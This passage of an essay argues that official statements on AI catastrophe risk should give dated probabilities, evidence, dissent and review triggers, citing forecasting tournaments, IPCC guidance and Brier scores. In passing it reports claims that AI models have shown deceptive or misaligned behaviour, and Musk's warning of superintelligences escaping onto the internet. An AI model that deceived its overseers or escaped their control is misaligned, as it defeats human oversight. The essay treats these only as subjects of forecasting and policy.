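| Evidence | What the judgement rests on, and how good it is |
| Dissent | How many of the experts disagree, and by how much |
| Lead time | How long preparation would take |
| What would change the judgement | Developments that would raise or lower the probability |
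| Review date | When the authors will look again, even if nothing seems to have changed |

In 2016 the first AI100 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The version below shows how that statement might have read with all eight elements. Its numbers, including the count of dissenters, are illustrative and do not reflect what the panel believed.

> We put the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of the world's people at 0.1 percent by the end of 2020, 3 percent by the end of 2035 and 10 percent by the end of 2065. Our evidence is weak. It consists mainly of surveys of researchers and the fact that each of today's systems does one narrow job. Of our 17 members, four put the 2035 figure above 10 percent and five put it below 0.1 percent. Preparing might take 15 years. We would raise these figures if a single system learned many unrelated tasks without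 being rebuilt for each, and lower them if researchers found a reliable way to check an AI system's goals. We will review them in September 2018, or sooner if either happens.

The new version distinguishes someone who held these views from someone who thought the danger was zero, whereas both could have signed the original sentence. AI100's annotators passed over the original without comment in 2021. The new version would have given them a reason to reconsider it, because language models had arguably met the first condition by then.

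Few people would read beyond the first sentence, so the event, the numbers and the dates belong there. The House of Lords committee put its time limits in the body of its 2024 report but left them out of the summary.

Defining the event needs the most care. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave AI only a 2 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, but a 40 percent chance by 2030. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after a proof is published before deciding. A proof published in 2026 could not count until 2028, however quickly mathematicians accepted it. Anyone who took the 2 percent as a judgement of AI's mathematical ability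 would have been badly misled.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. The controls did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models. Precise wording makes a forecast checkable, but forecasters also have to explain in plain words what the wording leaves out.

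### Why one horizon misleads

Suppose a disaster has a steady 1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 3 percent over three years, 10 percent over ten and 26 percent over thirty. An official could truthfully call the disaster very unlikely within three years, and a campaigner could truthfully tell parents that their baby has a one in four chance of seeing it by age thirty.

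If preparation takes ten years, the three-year figure is of little use for planning. Starting now leaves a 10 percent chance that the disaster comes before preparation is finished, and waiting three years raises that chance to about 12 percent.

The risk from AI is unlikely to stay the same from year to year, so a single yearly rate would mislead too. The Forecasting Research Institute handled this by asking experts about three dates and two speeds of AI progress. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe.

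| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for rapid progress imply a risk of roughly 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. The figures are medians of separate answers, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what any one expert thinks. Still, a minister can learn much more from the six numbers than from "not imminent", including that the speed of progress in the next few years affects the risk for the rest of the century.

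A statement should also make clear that it does not cover what happens after its last date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a member of the first AI100 panel, did this in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025), where he wrote that none of his forecasts for the decade to 2036 covers what might happen afterwards.

### How likely, and how sure

When officials call an AI risk "unlikely", the word doesn't indicate how strong their grounds are. An expert might give even odds on both a coin toss and a chess match between two strangers, with excellent grounds for the first judgement and almost none for the second. One new fact about the players could completely change the odds on the match.

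The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, uses two scales to express uncertainty. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a probability, with seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" (up to 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (at least 99 percent). Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Report authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They must also write a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the judgement. Such an account would have been useful for the Lords committee's three-year forecast, which was based partly on submissions from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

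Several of the other rules would suit AI panels. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. If Sherman Kent's colleagues had done this, they would have discovered their disagreement about Yugoslavia before they published. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against staying too close to the previous edition's wording, and recommend reporting on unlikely outcomes that would do great harm.

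The likelihood terms themselves are a weaker example to follow. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33 percent, including both a one-in-four chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Under the guidance, a numerical range is preferable where the evidence supports one.

A single figure for a group can also hide how uncertain each expert is and how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a large panel of AI experts, about half the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group put it at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. An average of about 10 percent would represent neither group's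 view, so a panel split like this should publish both figures.

### Keeping score

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Many have the form "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them dated hedges. For others, he gives a year "by" which something will happen, or writes "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

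In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his 2018 predictions held up pretty well over eight years but were a little too optimistic, although many readers thought them pessimistic at the time. He had predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models met that prediction at the very start of the period, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

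The scorecard also shows how hard it is to grade one's own predictions. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. By 2026 the leading service, Waymo, was relying on remote staff to help its cars when they got stuck, so he could have said that it wasn't truly driverless. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counted such services anyway, and still judged his prediction safe because Waymo was only expanding from five cities to ten that year. That was fair, but he also claims accuracy for predictions he labels "hemming and hawing", where something seems to have arrived early but differs from what people had promised, and an outside judge might not always agree with him.

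Another weakness of a "no earlier than" prediction is that it still counts as correct if the event happens decades after the given date or never happens. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "having been not wrong". He also didn't attach probabilities, so readers can't tell which predictions he was nearly certain of.

When a forecast gives a probability, anyone can calculate its Brier score, which is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an official gives an event a 3 percent chance and it happens, the score is (0.03 − 1)², or 0.94. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0009. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

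Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by publishing a number they don't believe. Suppose an official believes the chance is 10 percent but publishes 3 percent to keep people calm. The expected score is 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.0009, or about 0.095, which is worse than the 0.090 expected from publishing 10 percent. The small gap shows that the score doesn't distinguish well between forecasts of rare events. If the disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 1 percent and one who gave it 10 percent both get nearly perfect scores. To tell them apart, a reader needs their forecasts on many other questions.

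### Promises that need no date

Governments and companies can also agree on what to do without agreeing on when a danger will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". If the protections are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or development. The main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get this help and that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the model.

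People who expect such a model soon can support the promise because it would bring protections soon, and those who think it is decades away can support it because they expect it to require little more than some testing until then. The essay also includes a present-tense hedge, that even the most powerful models of 2024 could not yet pose such risks. But it gives a rule for what to do when that stops being true, which the RAND and OpenAI statements of January 2024 lacked.

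It is hard to know when a model has reached the threshold. Developers can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make and release a real weapon, so they use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends leaving a buffer by starting protections when tests suggest that the threshold is near. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this in 2025.

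A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, raises a different doubt by imagining a promise made in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have now done so, or nearly so, while development continued. People tend to find reasons why a threshold matters less once they have reached it, and wording as loose as "what looks like deceptive behaviour" would have made that easy. A commitment would be harder to explain away if it named a test and had someone outside the company judge the result.

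Forecasters can use the same method to decide when to reconsider. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two triggers for abandoning the assumption that AGI is far off: AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves, and the automation of more than half of AI research. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's internal index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still set and supervised the tasks, so this isn't quite the same measure as the second trigger. But a panel that met only each February would have missed the whole rise.

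Fixed review dates need to be close together because AI can come close to a year-end forecast months early. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median answer was 3.4 hours. METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

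A trigger should also be evidence that would change people's minds. METR (2025) reported experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. If AI outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median estimates would rise to 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. The estimates would barely change if AI beat people at a set of day-long research tasks, because many of the forecasters already expected that by 2027. By this standard, the day-long tasks would be a poor trigger for a government to choose.

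### No assumed ceiling

AI100's first panel had also written that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. A few months later, researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The nineteenth principle is instead to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because there is no consensus about them. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the list, and the California Legislature's *California ACR 96* (2023) repeats the principles.

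Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle but told Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that it suggested an immediate danger of superhuman AI and could distract people from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorism. The principle gives no timeframe, so Weld inferred the immediacy. Other readers are likely to do the same, and drafters could prevent this by saying that the probability is low for the next few years.

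Another researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, wanted to prepare for AI that is as capable as possible, just as cryptographers assume the most capable attacker. If the assumption was wrong, he said, "we will still be in great shape". That ignores the money and effort wasted on preparing for something that never comes. The twenty-first principle is more balanced because it calls for planning in proportion to a risk's "expected impact". Expected impact is the harm multiplied by its probability, so applying the principle requires at least a rough number.

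### False precision

Critics of such numbers can object that "3 percent by 2035" sounds like a measurement but is a guess. The IPCC's rules partly support them. When scientists understand a process poorly, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe the evidence and the main factors without assigning even a level of confidence. Loss of control may well be such a process, in which case the International AI Safety Report was right to give no probability.

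Estimates of tiny risks can also vary enormously with the format people use to give them. In a forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed out that members of the public who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, had produced estimates about a million times lower than those who used percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team. In his opinion, experts were likely to be less susceptible because most had already thought about the subject.

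Many decisions don't require a precise probability. If a research programme is worth its cost at any probability above one in a thousand, officials should fund it whether the true figure is one in a hundred or one in ten. They can publish that whole range and explain that they would fund the programme anywhere within it. If the experts' range runs from one in a million to one in ten, it can't settle the decision, but a minister should still know how wide it is, and can't learn that from the phrase "not imminent".

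### Political cost

An official who publishes a 3 percent chance of catastrophe can expect alarming headlines that week and calls to resign if the catastrophe happens. Saying "not imminent" avoids both. Naming a period also invites jokes, like the one Lord Strasburger made about the three years the Lords committee named.

Vague statements can also anger the public, as British officials learned when people felt betrayed over BSE. But that anger came years later, and a minister who expects to be in another job by then has little reason to worry about it. Appeals to candour are therefore unlikely to change much on their own.

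It would help if someone other than politicians estimated the probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A minister could then respond to an independent estimate of, say, 3 percent, much as finance ministers respond to independent economic forecasts. Following the IPCC's advice to state a risk both ways, as a 3 percent chance that something happens and a 97 percent chance that it doesn't, might also lead to calmer headlines.

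### The poor record of numerical forecasts

The best test of the numbers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and 6 percent of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's forecasts much after four months of discussion, even with rewards for persuading others.

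By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* compares those answers with the forecasts.

| AI result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
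| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities would earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Always answering 50 percent would have done far better.

The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The people who did best on these questions also did not hold distinctive views about the long-term risks. A good short-term record is therefore weak support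 for anyone's estimate for 2100.

Some numerical forecasts have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They overestimated progress on one coding test and underestimated it on a hacking test. They were worse at predicting real-world effects. They forecast that three leading AI companies would reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating to High, which it did.

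This record is a good reason to distrust a precise probability for a distant year, but not to go back to using words instead of numbers. The vague statements of 2016 came from similar experts and may have been just as far off, but nobody can measure the error in "not on the horizon". The tournament's forecasters gave numbers, so readers know that they underestimated how fast AI would progress and can allow for that next time. Readers should also use the median of many people's forecasts, which was considerably more accurate in the tournament than a typical member's forecast.

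### Dated alarms

Warnings need the same elements as reassurances. In 2014 Elon Musk commented on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous" was within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared. IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed it was genuine but said he had meant to send it privately.

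Unlike the AI100 panel, Musk gave an end date, and his ten years ran out in 2024, but he left the event vague. The fuller text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* suggests he meant "digital superintelligences" escaping onto the internet. Nothing like that had happened by the end of 2024, so on this reading his prediction was wrong. If "something seriously dangerous" could mean any harmful use of AI, the prediction is untestable, because almost any year would include an example.

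He also gave no probability. "10 years at most" sounds like certainty, and a 100 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If he privately thought the chance was 20 percent, saying so would have scored 0.04 and given listeners less reason to dismiss the next warning. He was right that AI was improving very quickly, but people who remember only the missed deadline may overlook that.

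Byron Reese replied to Musk in Entrepreneur that AI like that in films was a century or more away. This reassurance also has a date, but no one who read it as an adult is likely to live long enough to check it. If Reese had also given a ten-year figure, readers could have compared his judgement with Musk's.

Warnings also need a condition more often than reassurances do, because a warning that people act on may prevent what it predicts. If an expert warns of a major AI-driven cyberattack by 2028 and companies repair their systems in time, the expert will seem to have been wrong even though the warning helped. The expert can avoid this by giving a conditional forecast, such as "a 30 percent chance by 2028 if companies keep their current defences, and 10 percent if they replace old systems". This also shows a minister how much replacing those systems would reduce the risk.

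Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. "Imminent" is as vague in a warning as in a reassurance, and because it sets no date, a chief executive can repeat it every year without having to admit a mistake. A legislator who is told that superintelligence is or isn't imminent can ask for a year and the percentage chance that it will arrive by then.
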